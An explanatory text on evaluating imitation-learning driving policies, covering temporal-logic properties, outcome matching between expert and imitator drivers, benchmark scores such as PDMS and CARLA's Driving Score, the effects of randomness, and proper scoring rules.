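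The margin used earlier for "no collision", the smallest value of $h$ during the drive, is the special case where the formula is $G(h \ge 0)$. Taking a minimum or maximum, or changing a sign, never makes the difference between two rollouts' margins larger than the largest difference between their underlying signals. The earlier guarantee that rollouts close enough together share a verdict therefore holds for any formula built with these operators.

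### Three properties for crossing an intersection

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a car crosses an intersection while another may rush through it, ignoring traffic laws. Let $d(t)$ be the distance between the two cars, $v(t)$ the speed of the car under test, and $b(t)$ its braking as a share of the maximum. Their three properties are then

$$\varphi_1 = G\,(d(t) > 0), \qquad \varphi_2 = G\,(v(t) > 0), \qquad \varphi_3 = G\,(b(t) \le 0.4),$$

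or no collision, no halt and no abrupt braking. The margins are the smallest distance, the lowest speed, and 0.4 minus the hardest braking. A car that gets within 1.2 metres of the other, stops completely and brakes at up to 0.55 falls under $\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2 \wedge \neg\varphi_3$.

"No halt" is a useful property for measuring fidelity because the expert stops in some scenarios and not in others, and a faithful imitator should stop in the same ones. It is not a rule of good driving, since the law often requires drivers to stop. A property that both drivers satisfy in every scenario shows no difference between them, however important it is for safety.

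The formula for $\varphi_1$ simplifies what the program does. Shah and colleagues count a collision with any object as a violation, but calculate the margin only from the distance to the other car. If the car hit a barrier while the other car was 20 metres away, it would violate the property but still have a margin of +20. Outcome matching would still be correct, because it uses only the verdict. But Shah and colleagues also use the margins to search for scenarios that produce a chosen outcome, and there the +20 would be misleading.

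Small details of a formula can also change the verdict. If the car starts from rest, $G(v(t)>0)$ fails at the first instant, so the interval has to begin after the car has moved off. A simulated car that has effectively stopped may still creep at a millimetre per second, so a threshold such as 0.1 m/s is safer than zero. $\varphi_3$ fails if braking reaches 0.41 for a single step. To ignore such spikes, an evaluator can write $G\,F_{[0,0.2]}\,(b(t)\le 0.4)$, which fails only if braking stays above 0.4 for longer than 0.2 seconds.

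### Eight outcomes or a thousand

Since $l$ properties produce $2^l$ specifications, three properties give 8 and ten give 1,024. Placing a rollout in the right specification takes only $l$ checks, but collecting enough drives for each outcome is harder. Shah and colleagues ensured that their test sets contained at least 20 expert drives per outcome, which requires at least 160 drives for 8 outcomes and 20,480 for 1,024.

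In practice, many combinations never occur. Chang and colleagues checked simulated drives against 19 rules, which allow 524,288 combinations. In 3,000 drives through scenarios with pedestrians, a policy trained by reinforcement learning produced 350 of these combinations, even though the search was designed to find violations. That is still fewer than nine drives per observed combination on average.

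Adding a property can split one outcome into several but can never merge two, so the match rate either falls or stays the same. A match rate of 80% on three properties is therefore not comparable with 60% on ten.

Shah and colleagues do not think the number of specifications is a serious obstacle, because a few properties were enough in their experiments. For longer lists, they propose property weights. The user gives each property a weight between 0 and 1 for drives that satisfy it, and drives that break it get the complement. Multiplying these numbers gives a weight for each specification. In their example, the user is very interested in collisions, so "no collision" gets 0.1 and "within the speed limit" gets 0.6:

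| | Within the speed limit (0.6) | Over the speed limit (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **No collision (0.1)** | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Collision (0.9)** | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weights guide the search for new training scenarios. If collisions at a legal speed and uneventful drives are equally under-represented, the search gives the collisions nine times the priority. The weights aren't used to calculate the match rate, and they don't reduce the number of outcomes. With ten properties, the average weight is just under 0.001.

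Multiplication also limits which priorities the user can set. No choice of weights gives high priority to both collisions at a legal speed and speeding without a collision while giving low priority to the other two outcomes. An evaluator who wants fewer outcomes has to drop properties or merge specifications. For example, treating every collision as one outcome would reduce Shah and colleagues' eight outcomes to five.

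### Moving the braking threshold

The 40% threshold for abrupt braking is a judgement call, so Shah and colleagues repeated their experiment on the human-derived expert with thresholds from 20% to 50%. They tested on 500 drives in randomly chosen scenarios, without adding examples of rare outcomes. Whenever the expert broke the braking property, they checked whether the imitator broke it too.

As the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of episodes in which the expert braked abruptly fell from just under 30% to just over 20%, and matching hardly changed. At 0.5, the share was below 10% and matching fell sharply. The pattern was the same for imitators trained with Shah and colleagues' method, which looks for scenarios with rare or mismatched outcomes, and for a baseline trained on random scenarios. The random baseline does not use the threshold to choose scenarios, so a worse choice of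 training data cannot explain its fall. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the rarity of such braking, along with the expert's short bursts of hard braking mentioned earlier.

The test covers one property and one expert, and the result at 0.5 rests on fewer than 50 drives. It also ignores false alarms, so an imitator that braked hard in every drive would score 100%. Still, it shows that a match rate can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Evaluators can easily report match rates at several thresholds, because they only have to rerun the monitor on existing rollouts.

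### Rules from traffic law

Traffic law is another source of properties, and researchers have translated parts of it into temporal logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey, describes several such projects. Esterle and colleagues formalised highway rules from the German traffic code. Maierhofer and colleagues formalised rules on following distances and overtaking from German law and the Vienna Convention, and later added rules on right of way and traffic lights at intersections. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote several rules in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and verified some of them, including one on safe distances. Most projects cover only part of a traffic code because encoding all of it is laborious.

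Translation forces engineers to settle questions that the law leaves open. Suppose a law requires a "sufficient" distance to the car in front, and an engineer interprets this as two seconds of travel at the current speed:

$$G\,\big(\text{gap}(t) - 2\,v(t) \ge 0\big)$$

At 15 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 30 metres, so a gap of 24 metres gives a margin of −6 metres. If another car cuts in, the gap may become too short through no fault of the driver. A fairer version would allow the driver a few seconds to restore it, and whoever writes the specification has to choose how many.

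A formula removes ambiguity, but the people who care about the result may not be able to read the formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies that cast doubt on how interpretable STL specifications are. A driving instructor could check a property more easily by watching recordings of drives that just pass and just fail it than by reading its formula.

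### Rulebooks and priorities

Rules can conflict. Chang and colleagues give the example of a Waymo vehicle that could not both stay in its lane and avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road, so it swerved into the next lane. A rulebook handles such conflicts by ranking the rules, although some may share a rank or have no fixed order between them.

Chang and colleagues give each drive an error value, which is the sum of the penalties for the rules it breaks. The penalty for breaking rule $r$ is $2^{m_r}$, where $m_r$ is the number of rules ranked below $r$. In their example, four rules have penalties of 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a drive that involves a collision and passes too close to something on the right has an error value of $8+1=9$. The penalties are powers of two so that breaking a rule is always worse than breaking every rule below it. In the example, the three lower penalties add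 up to 6, which is less than the 8 for a collision.

The error value is a rule score, but it is closely related to outcome matching. If no rules are tied, their weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the error value is a binary number whose digits show which rules the drive broke. Two drives then have the same error value exactly when they have the same outcome. If Shah and colleagues' properties are ranked in the order collision, halt, abrupt braking, their weights are 4, 2 and 1. A drive that halts after abrupt braking then scores 3, and a drive with only a collision scores 4. An evaluator could use these values to separate serious mismatches from minor ones. If rules are tied, different outcomes can have the same error value. In the four-rule example, breaking either of the lowest two rules adds 1 to the error value.

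There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to order 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. They compared the resulting preferences with human judgements of alternative trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook matched the majority judgement on 80.9% of pairs, compared with roughly 84% for the median human annotator. In one scenario where pedestrians approached the car, the rulebook ranked changing lanes to restore clearance above holding course, but most people preferred holding course.

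They also tried different wordings of the same rules. By default, a car breaks the rule about staying on the correct side of the road if any part of it crosses over. Checking only the car's centre changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs. Measuring clearance by the sum of all violations instead of the worst moment changed it in 6 pairs. Overall agreement with people changed by at most about two percentage points, so someone looking only at that total would have missed most of these changes.

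Chang and colleagues also measure how badly a drive breaks each rule. For collisions between vehicles, they use the kinetic energy the vehicles lose, so a crash counts as worse than a scrape.

### The rules inside benchmark scores

Driving benchmarks come with ready-made rules, usually combined into one rule score. The NAVSIM benchmark's PDM Score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give it as

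$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC, no at-fault collision, falls to zero if the car causes a collision, with a softer penalty for hitting a static object. DAC, drivable area compliance, measures whether the car's whole footprint stays on the drivable surface. EP, ego progress, compares the distance covered along the route with an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone (*MORE*, 2026). TTC is time to collision, and C is comfort. A plan with progress of 0.8 and full marks on everything else scores $(4+5+2)/12 \approx 0.92$, or zero if it also leaves the drivable area.

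Evaluators multiply the component scores within each scene and then average across scenes, so multiplying the average components does not give the overall score, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out. If a policy has one collision and one departure from the road across two scenes and is otherwise perfect, its average NC and average DAC are both 0.5. The overall score is 0.5 if both failures happen in the same scene and zero if they happen in different scenes. Outcome matching requires knowing which failures occurred together, which a table of component averages does not show.

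*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM with an extended score, for which *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,(\text{EP}+\text{TTC})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{HC}+\text{EC})}{16}.$$

DDC penalises driving against the lane's direction, and TLC penalises running red lights. A plan fails LK (lane keeping) if it stays too far from the centre line for too long. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the evaluator turns this check off at intersections, where the marked centre lines may be unreliable. HC measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's earlier motion, and EC measures how well successive plans agree. The evaluator also ignores most violations that the human driver committed in the same scene.

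The new version can also test recovery from errors. The policy plans once from the real recording, then again from about twelve synthetic views near the end of its first plan (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*). The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

The penalty factor in CARLA's Driving Score is the product of one term for each infraction on the route. Wang and colleagues list 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A policy that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $0.6\times0.7=0.42$.

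CARLA's protocol also multiplies the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes, reports speed separately and allows more time. The driving model Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 out of 100 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

None of these totals can replace a specification. Under CARLA's protocol, an expert who runs a red light and an imitator who drives too slowly can both score 0.70. The weights also build in trade-offs. In the PDM Score, failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score as much as making no progress. Halder and colleagues warn that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them. For outcome matching, an evaluator can drop the weights and use the components as properties. Progress then needs a threshold, while collisions and red lights are already pass or fail.

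### A comfort score that rises when the car stands still

A sensible property still needs a correct program to check it. Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, but *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly measures how long a car stands still. In tests of eight driving models on all 220 routes, the correlation between comfort and the share of time spent stationary was 0.97. UniAD and VAD, which stood still almost half the time, had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest Driving Scores.

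Bench2Drive adapted the check from nuPlan, which tests six quantities, including acceleration, turning rate and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). nuPlan's limits come from human driving recorded ten times a second, with angles in radians, whereas CARLA records twenty times a second and uses degrees. The adapted code still assumed ten samples a second, which doubled the jerk values, and it compared degrees with limits in radians, which inflated the turning rate about 57 times. It also compared the turning rate, instead of its rate of change, with the limit for turning acceleration. As a result, nearly every second in which the car moved failed the test.

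The comfort score was the share of one-second segments that passed. A stationary car always passes, so a car that got stuck kept adding passing segments. Correcting the calculations reduced the correlation between the score and stationary time only to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 segments of equal length, so that standing still no longer added passing segments, and the correlation fell to 0.06. They note that the change was designed to have this effect, so the low figure does not prove that the new score measures comfort well. As a separate check, they found that models that drove faster relative to traffic tended to get lower comfort scores, as expected, though eight models are too few to be sure.

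Outcome matching would not have exposed this fault. If "comfortable throughout" were a property, the faulty code would fail almost every drive by either driver, so the two drivers would match nearly every time. A monitor therefore needs to be tested separately, on drives where the right answer is known. A gentle drive by a person would have revealed the unit errors, and a parked car the problem with one-second segments.

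A parked car can satisfy a correctly written "always" property, since it never brakes hard or exceeds the speed limit. If the specification also includes an "eventually" property, such as reaching the far side of the intersection, a car that never moves has a different outcome from one that drives across smoothly.

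## Running the expert and the imitator through the same scenarios

Once a program can check each property, the evaluator needs a simulator that can put both drivers in the same situation. The evaluator chooses a scenario, lets the expert drive it, resets the simulator and lets the imitator drive it. The program checks both rollouts, and the evaluator records which specification each one falls under. Repeating this with a few hundred scenarios produces a list of paired outcomes.

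In a paired test, the expert and the imitator start from the same traffic, so any difference in their outcomes has to come from the drivers or from chance. If they faced different scenarios, the imitator might collide more often only because it met worse traffic.

Both rollouts must also end by the same rule. A rollout can end when the car reaches its destination, breaks a safety condition or runs out of time. The choice of rule can change the recorded outcome. For example, if a collision ends the rollout at once, a car that would have halted after the crash is not recorded as halting.

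### An intersection with a reckless second car

In the intersection experiments of Shah and colleagues, a scenario is one setting of the following parameters:

- the side of the intersection from which the second car arrives, and how far away it starts
- whether the second car turns left, turns right or goes straight
- the second car's minimum and maximum speed
- how far from the intersection the car under test starts

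A simple program accelerates the second car to its maximum speed as it crosses. According to Shah and colleagues, this program does not respond to the car under test, so the expert and the imitator face the same threat.

In three of the four experiments, the expert was CARLA's autopilot, going straight, turning left or turning right. In the fourth, it was the network fitted to two hours of human driving, which only went straight. The human driver used a steering wheel and pedal, with instructions to cross as quickly as possible while avoiding collisions if possible. Someone with those instructions will take risks, which is useful for studying whether imitators reproduce mistakes.

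In the two turning experiments, the imitator controlled only the throttle. Shah and colleagues left the steering to the autopilot because steering through a turn is hard to learn from so little data. These two experiments therefore don't test whether an imitator can reproduce steering mistakes.

### When a network stands in for the person

Shah and colleagues needed at least 1,500 expert drives for one experiment, which compared four ways of choosing training scenarios. Each method started from 200 recorded drives and added 100 more in each of two rounds, and the test set took another 500. The minimum of 1,500 assumes that all four methods shared the first 200. A person driving that much would get tired and would also get better at the intersection, so their driving would change during the experiment, which wouldn't happen with a network as the expert.

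The drawback is that the match rate then measures agreement with the network. If the network matches the person's outcome in a share $a$ of scenarios, and the imitator matches the network's in a share $b$, the imitator is guaranteed to match the person's in at least a share $a+b-1$. For example, if both rates are 80%, the guaranteed match is only 60%. Shah and colleagues do not report how often their network matched the person, so their results do not show how well the imitators would match a human driver. An evaluator could estimate $a$ by having the person drive a few dozen new scenarios once each.

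A network may also be easier to copy than a person because its driving may be more regular. Fitting it to recordings can remove the person's occasional lapses, for the same reason that an imitator may learn never to brake hard.

Another difficulty is that the expert and the imitator may perceive different things. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio et al., 2024) calls this the imitation gap and illustrates it with a maze in which the expert always knows where the goal is, while the imitator sees only a small area around itself. The expert never has to search, so its recordings contain no searching and the imitator does not learn to search. When the expert had the same limited view, the imitator quickly learned to solve the maze.

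Shah and colleagues' imitator has only a noisy and sometimes blocked view of the second car. If the expert sees that car more clearly, some mismatches are unavoidable with any training method. One way to find out how many mismatches are unavoidable is to train another imitator on noise-free inputs and see how much the match rate improves.

### When there is only a recording

Evaluators often have only recordings of people driving in real traffic, with no expert available. Each recording gives the expert's outcome in one scenario. The imitator can start from the same situation, but something must then control the other vehicles.

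The simplest way to control the other cars is to replay their recorded movements, as nuPlan's replayed traffic does, but then they cannot react to the imitator. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, note that replayed cars seem much more aggressive than real drivers because they never give way. Simple rule-based cars are too accommodating.

Besides creating mismatches that would not happen on the road, replay can hide ones that would, including collisions. Wang and colleagues describe a policy that cuts in narrowly ahead of another car. In a replay, the other car carries on as recorded and the manoeuvre looks safe, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve, causing a crash.

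When learned policies control the other cars, those cars can respond to the traffic around them, but the scene soon stops resembling the recording. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, replaced 100 cars in recorded highway scenes with policy-driven ones and simulated 20 seconds at a time. They point out that small differences compound, so two nearly identical scenes can look very different after a few seconds. They compared lane changes and spacing between vehicles with the human data, a comparison that does not require each car to repeat what its human driver did.

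The recorded verdicts may also be wrong. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. On average, 4.2% of the human trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Since the dataset consists of normal driving, Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, such as a box drawn slightly too large around a vehicle. An imitator that avoids such a "collision" is scored as a mismatch, even though the person didn't collide either.

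### Getting rare outcomes into the test

A few hundred random scenarios may contain no example of some outcomes. Shah and colleagues required at least 20 expert drives per outcome in each test set of 500, so they used rejection sampling, drawing scenarios at random, running the expert, and keeping only drives with an outcome that was still missing. They drew the scenarios uniformly over all parameters rather than with their own search method, which might have favoured imitators trained with it.

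Three of the eight outcomes in the human-derived expert's test set have exactly 20 drives, which suggests that they would have had fewer without this step. The step noticeably affects the overall rates. The expert braked abruptly in 145 of the 500 drives (29%), compared with just over 20% in the separate set of random drives used to vary the braking threshold. Without those three outcomes, it braked abruptly in 105 of 440 drives (24%).

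A match rate calculated over such a test set describes a mixture that the expert would not normally produce. To get the rate for ordinary random scenarios, the evaluator weights each outcome's match rate $m_\varphi$ by $f_\varphi$, the share of random scenarios in which the expert has that outcome:

$$\text{match rate at natural frequencies} = \sum_{\varphi} f_\varphi\, m_\varphi$$

Suppose three rare outcomes each occur in 0.5% of random scenarios but together make up 60 of the 500 scenarios in the test set. An imitator matches the expert's outcome in 20% of these rare cases and 90% of the others. Its match rate is 81.6% on the test set, but $0.985\times 0.9 + 0.015\times 0.2 \approx 89\%$ on random scenarios.

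This works because rejection sampling changes only how many drives of each outcome enter the test. The 20 drives kept for a rare outcome are still a random sample of all the drives with that outcome. If an optimiser had searched for them, it might have found 20 versions of the same crash, and $m_\varphi$ would describe only that crash.

The frequencies $f_\varphi$ can come from a separate random sample, but that sample may miss a very rare outcome. If an outcome never occurs in 500 drives, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its frequency is below about 0.6%. Counting the draws during rejection sampling takes less work. If the twentieth example turns up on draw 4,000, then $19/3999$, or about 0.48%, is an unbiased estimate of the outcome's frequency.

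"Natural" here describes only the simulator's settings. Shah and colleagues gave every parameter a uniform distribution, so a second car is as likely to be fast as slow. To estimate a match rate for real roads, an evaluator would also have to weight each scenario by how common it is in real traffic compared with the test. The weighting requires traffic data, and a few heavily weighted scenarios can make the estimate unreliable.

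### Choosing new scenarios for training

Shah and colleagues use the same paired comparison to improve the imitator. Their method, Specification-Guided Data Aggregation, tries to spend the expert's time on scenarios where the imitator is likely to be wrong. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the imitator on all the expert drives collected so far.
2. Let the imitator drive 200 new scenarios in the simulator. The first 100 are random, and a search chooses the other 100 to produce outcomes that are still scarce.
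3. Select 100 of these scenarios, favouring outcomes on which the expert and the imitator often disagreed in the previous round. In the first round there is nothing to compare yet, so the selection is random.
4. Have the expert drive the selected scenarios, and add the recordings to the training data.

In step 2, the search repeatedly picks a target outcome and then looks for a scenario that produces it. An outcome's priority is the number of drives with the most common outcome minus the number with that outcome. With counts of 60, 30 and 10, the priorities are 0, 30 and 50. The search picks targets using an upper confidence bound, which also accounts for how often it has already tried each outcome, so it doesn't use all its attempts on one that may be impossible.

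The program uses Bayesian optimisation to find a suitable scenario. This method builds a statistical model of how the parameters affect the result, then tests the most promising settings. The search favours scenarios that meet the target specification by a large margin. It also adds a bonus to the score of a successful scenario that is far from earlier successes, which makes the search more likely to find different kinds of crash.

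The search runs on the imitator because simulated drives take fewer resources than expert drives. But if the imitator has never learned to brake hard, no scenario will make it do so, and the search cannot find the situations in which the expert would brake hard. Such a scenario can still enter the training data, but it will look like an uneventful drive until the expert has driven it. The random half of the pool therefore remains important.

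Shah and colleagues note that their method can be combined with DAgger, since their method selects the scenario and DAgger selects when to consult the expert during a drive.

### When the same driver has different outcomes

The paired test is simplest if a driver always does the same thing in the same scenario. Shah and colleagues assume a deterministic simulator, but in practice outcomes can vary between runs.

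Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that a human may act differently each time the same traffic scene comes up, so their learned policies sample each action from a distribution. An imitator with noisy inputs also varies from run to run, even if its network is deterministic.

The simulator can vary too. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different Driving Scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results. Wang and colleagues reported that a model's Driving Score on Bench2Drive varies by about 5 points across different seeds. Published scores usually come from a single run, so a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

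If CARLA rollouts usually diverge only after a collision, the "no collision" result is fairly reliable. Results for whether the car stops or brakes abruptly after the crash are less reliable. Ending every drive at the first collision would remove this source of variation, but the evaluation would ignore what happens next.

Randomness in the drivers is a more serious problem, as the earlier example of a policy that brakes at random showed. In general, suppose that in a given scenario the expert breaks a property with probability $p$, and the imitator independently breaks it with probability $q$. They match if both break it or neither does:

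$$\Pr(\text{match}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Outcome matching penalises an imitator for reproducing the expert's randomness. Suppose the expert breaks the property with probability $p=0.7$. A perfect copy also breaks it with probability $q=0.7$, and its outcome matches the expert's with probability $0.49+0.09=58\%$. A policy that always breaks the property has $q=1$ and matches with probability 70%. The match probability is linear in $q$ with slope $2p-1$, so a policy that always breaks the property scores best when $p$ is above one half, and one that never breaks it scores best when $p$ is below one half.

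The penalty grows with the number of properties. If the expert breaks each of three properties independently with probability 0.7, a perfect copy matches the expert on all three in only $0.58^3\approx 20\%$ of runs, while a policy that always breaks all three matches in $0.7^3\approx 34\%$.

So a low match rate can mean that the imitator is poor or that the expert is unpredictable. Running the expert twice in each scenario and measuring how often it matches itself helps distinguish the two. An imitator with a match rate of 60% looks weak if the expert matches itself 95% of the time, but not if the expert matches itself only 62% of the time. A policy can still exceed the expert's self-match rate, as the one that always breaks the property does in the example.

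### Equal collision rates and unrelated collisions

One way to avoid penalising randomness is to compare only the overall rates, but, as noted earlier, two drivers can have equal collision rates without ever colliding in the same scenario. More generally, if each collides in 10% of scenarios and both collide in a share $x$, then each collides alone in $10\%-x$, and they agree about collisions in a share

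$$1-2\,(0.1-x) = 0.8+2x.$$

If the expert and the imitator each collide in 10% of scenarios, the share $x$ in which both collide can be anywhere from zero to 10%, and the share in which their outcomes agree can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If their collisions are independent, $x$ is $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ and they agree in 82% of scenarios.

Two different situations can produce that 82%. In one, the expert has a 10% chance of colliding in every scenario, and the imitator is a perfect copy. In the other, the expert always collides in one tenth of the scenarios, perhaps those where the second car comes from the left, while the imitator always collides in an unrelated tenth. A driving instructor would find the first imitator useful and the second misleading. We can tell the two situations apart by repeating the expert's drives, but not from the collision rates or a single paired run. The randomly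 colliding expert matches itself in 82% of scenarios, and the consistent one in 100%.

### Repeated runs and shared seeds

If the evaluator can run both drivers more than once, it is possible to compare their probabilities directly. Let $M_{EE}$ be the probability that two runs of the expert match, $M_{II}$ the same for the imitator, and $M_{EI}$ the probability that a run of the expert matches a run of the imitator. For one property,

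$$M_{EE} + M_{II} - 2M_{EI} = 2\,(p-q)^2,$$

which is zero only when $p=q$. In the example with $p=0.7$, the perfect copy gets $0.58+0.58-1.16=0$, while the policy that always breaks the property gets $0.58+1-1.40=0.18$. With more than two possible outcomes, the right-hand side becomes the sum of the squared differences between the two drivers' probabilities for each outcome. Two independent runs of each driver per scenario are enough for an unbiased estimate. A single scenario gives a very noisy figure, but the noise averages out over several hundred.

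Bulat and colleagues use repeated runs to compare drivers as one factor changes. In one test, two parked cars left a gap that shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. Each driver faced every width with three traffic seeds, and the researchers estimated the width at which that driver became more likely than not to try to pass. They calculated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the runs within each width.

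The drivers in the study included a rule-based autopilot and two learned policies, TFv6 and BridgeDrive, trained on its demonstrations. The autopilot began to attempt the gap at a width of 3.14 metres, and TFv6 at 2.82 metres (95% interval 2.59 to 3.06). BridgeDrive tried at every width, even when the gap was closed. A comparison like this shows where an imitator departs from its expert as well as how often. However, it takes a lot of computing time, and running all seven policies in the study took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

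Another approach is to give both drivers the same random numbers. If the traffic behaves randomly, a shared seed ensures that both drivers at least start with the same traffic. The drivers' own randomness can be shared too. Suppose both draw the same number between 0 and 1, and each breaks the property if the number is below its own probability, $p$ or $q$. They disagree only if the number falls between $p$ and $q$, so they match with probability $1-|p-q|$. A perfect copy matches every time, and the policy that always breaks the property matches 70% of the time.

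Using a shared random seed to match the expert and the imitator requires both to turn random numbers into behaviour in the same way. Two neural networks with the same sampling procedure might do so, at least until their situations diverge, but a human expert has no seed. Bulat and colleagues also found that fixing the seed in CARLA doesn't guarantee the same result even when the same driver repeats a scenario.

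### Scoring the imitator's probabilities

When the expert is a person who can drive each scenario only once, the evaluator can still run the imitator many times. The share of runs in which it breaks the property is an estimate of $q$, and the evaluator can treat this as a forecast of what the expert will do. A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which the true probability gets the best expected score. The Brier score is a common one. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the expert broke the property and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

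$$\mathbb{E}\,(q-y)^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Lower is better, and the minimum is at $q=p$. The second term is the expert's own unpredictability, which no imitator can reduce. For an expert with $p=0.7$, the measures compare as follows:

| Imitator's chance of breaking the property | Match rate, independent runs | Match rate, shared random number | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
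| 0.7 (perfect copy) | 58% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only the match rate from independent runs puts the perfect copy below the policy that always breaks the property.

The Brier score needs several runs of the imitator. With $K$ runs, chance variation in the estimate of $q$ adds $q(1-q)/K$ to the expected score. With one run, the perfect copy's score rises from 0.21 to 0.42, which equals its mismatch rate. With two runs, the score is 0.315, still worse than the 0.30 of the policy that always breaks the property. With 32 runs, the addition is less than 0.01. An evaluator who has only a few runs can correct for this by subtracting $\hat q(1-\hat q)/(K-1)$, where $\hat q$ is the observed share.

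The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. It works for any number of outcomes, but it is infinitely bad if the expert does something that the imitator never did in its runs. Evaluators usually prevent this by adding a small amount to every outcome's count.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known benchmark that compares distributions of driving behaviour is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which evaluates models that control simulated traffic. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Only one real continuation exists, so the benchmark estimates how probable it is based on the 32 simulated ones.

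Estimating the probability of an entire traffic scene would be impractical, so the benchmark uses a set of simpler features. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, it works as follows. As *SceneDiffuser (2024)* sets out, the evaluator pools the values from all 32 rollouts and all time steps into a histogram, which gives an estimated probability $\hat p$ for each range of values. It then looks up the real road user's value $F_t$ at each of the $T$ time steps and averages the logarithms:

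$$m = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat p(F_t)\Big)$$

A weighted average over the features gives the scenario's score, and the mean over scenarios gives the final score.

The latest version of the metric, from 2025, has ten features, listed on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. Four describe motion (linear and angular speed and acceleration), and three describe interactions (collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision). The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road edge, and running a red light, which is new in this version. Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but its *Challenges* page lists the leaderboards as still active.

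Because the histogram ignores timing, even an exact copy of the real traffic does not score 1. If a car drives at one speed half the time and at another speed the other half, an exact copy puts half of the histogram in each range. Every real value then has a probability of 0.5, so $m=0.5$. In the original 2023 version, 32 exact copies of the real future scored 0.722. Montali and colleagues ignored timing on purpose, so that a model could reproduce a behaviour without matching its exact timing, but this means braking early and braking late can look the same.

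The metric does reward variety in motion. Montali and colleagues tested a motion-prediction model that replanned ten times a second. It scored 0.338 when all 32 rollouts were the same and 0.421 when they varied.

Collisions work differently. As Cornelisse explains, the benchmark only records whether a road user collided at least once in a rollout. For a single road user that collides in a share $q$ of the rollouts, the likelihood is $q$ if the real one collided and $1-q$ if it did not. The benchmark then averages these likelihoods over scenarios, without taking logarithms first. If the real road user collides with probability $p$, the expected score is

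$$pq+(1-p)(1-q),$$

which is the match probability again. For collisions, the Sim Agents metric therefore has the same bias against faithful randomness as a single paired run, despite its 32 rollouts. Since real collisions have a probability far below one half, the best strategy is never to collide. Averaging the logarithms over scenarios would make it a proper score.

Collisions and leaving the road each make up 25% of the total score, according to Cornelisse. Cornelisse started with 32 rollouts that exactly copied recordings without collisions or off-road driving. Adding one collision to each rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed it.

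Cornelisse also scored a hypothetical policy that drives exactly like the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road. It got only 0.72 on 5,000 ordinary scenarios, because the recordings contain so many apparent collisions and departures from the road. Cornelisse concludes that benchmarks should treat safety as a separate requirement. That makes sense for a policy that will drive a real car, and for any use where the recorded errors are labelling mistakes. But a model of a student driver has to reproduce real collisions, so correcting the labels is better.

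A high score also does not mean that a policy drives safely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data (2026)*, a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest Sim Agents score, 0.755. Policies that learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves, with a little human data, scored 0.725 but collided less and completed more of their tasks.

The metric scores each feature separately, so it doesn't show whether a model collides only when speeding or at any speed. An evaluator who cares about such combinations can treat the whole specification as one feature, whose value records which properties a drive satisfies. Three properties give eight possible outcomes. The evaluator builds a histogram over these outcomes from the imitator's 32 rollouts, then takes the logarithmic score of the probability the histogram assigns to the expert's actual outcome.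 This method keeps the paired design, needs only one expert drive per scenario, and does not penalise an imitator for being as unpredictable as the expert.

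## Computing match rates

Once every scenario has an outcome for the expert and one for the imitator, the evaluator can count the pairs in a table with a row for each expert outcome and a column for each imitator outcome. Every match rate comes from this table, but the evaluator can calculate one in several ways, which measure different things.

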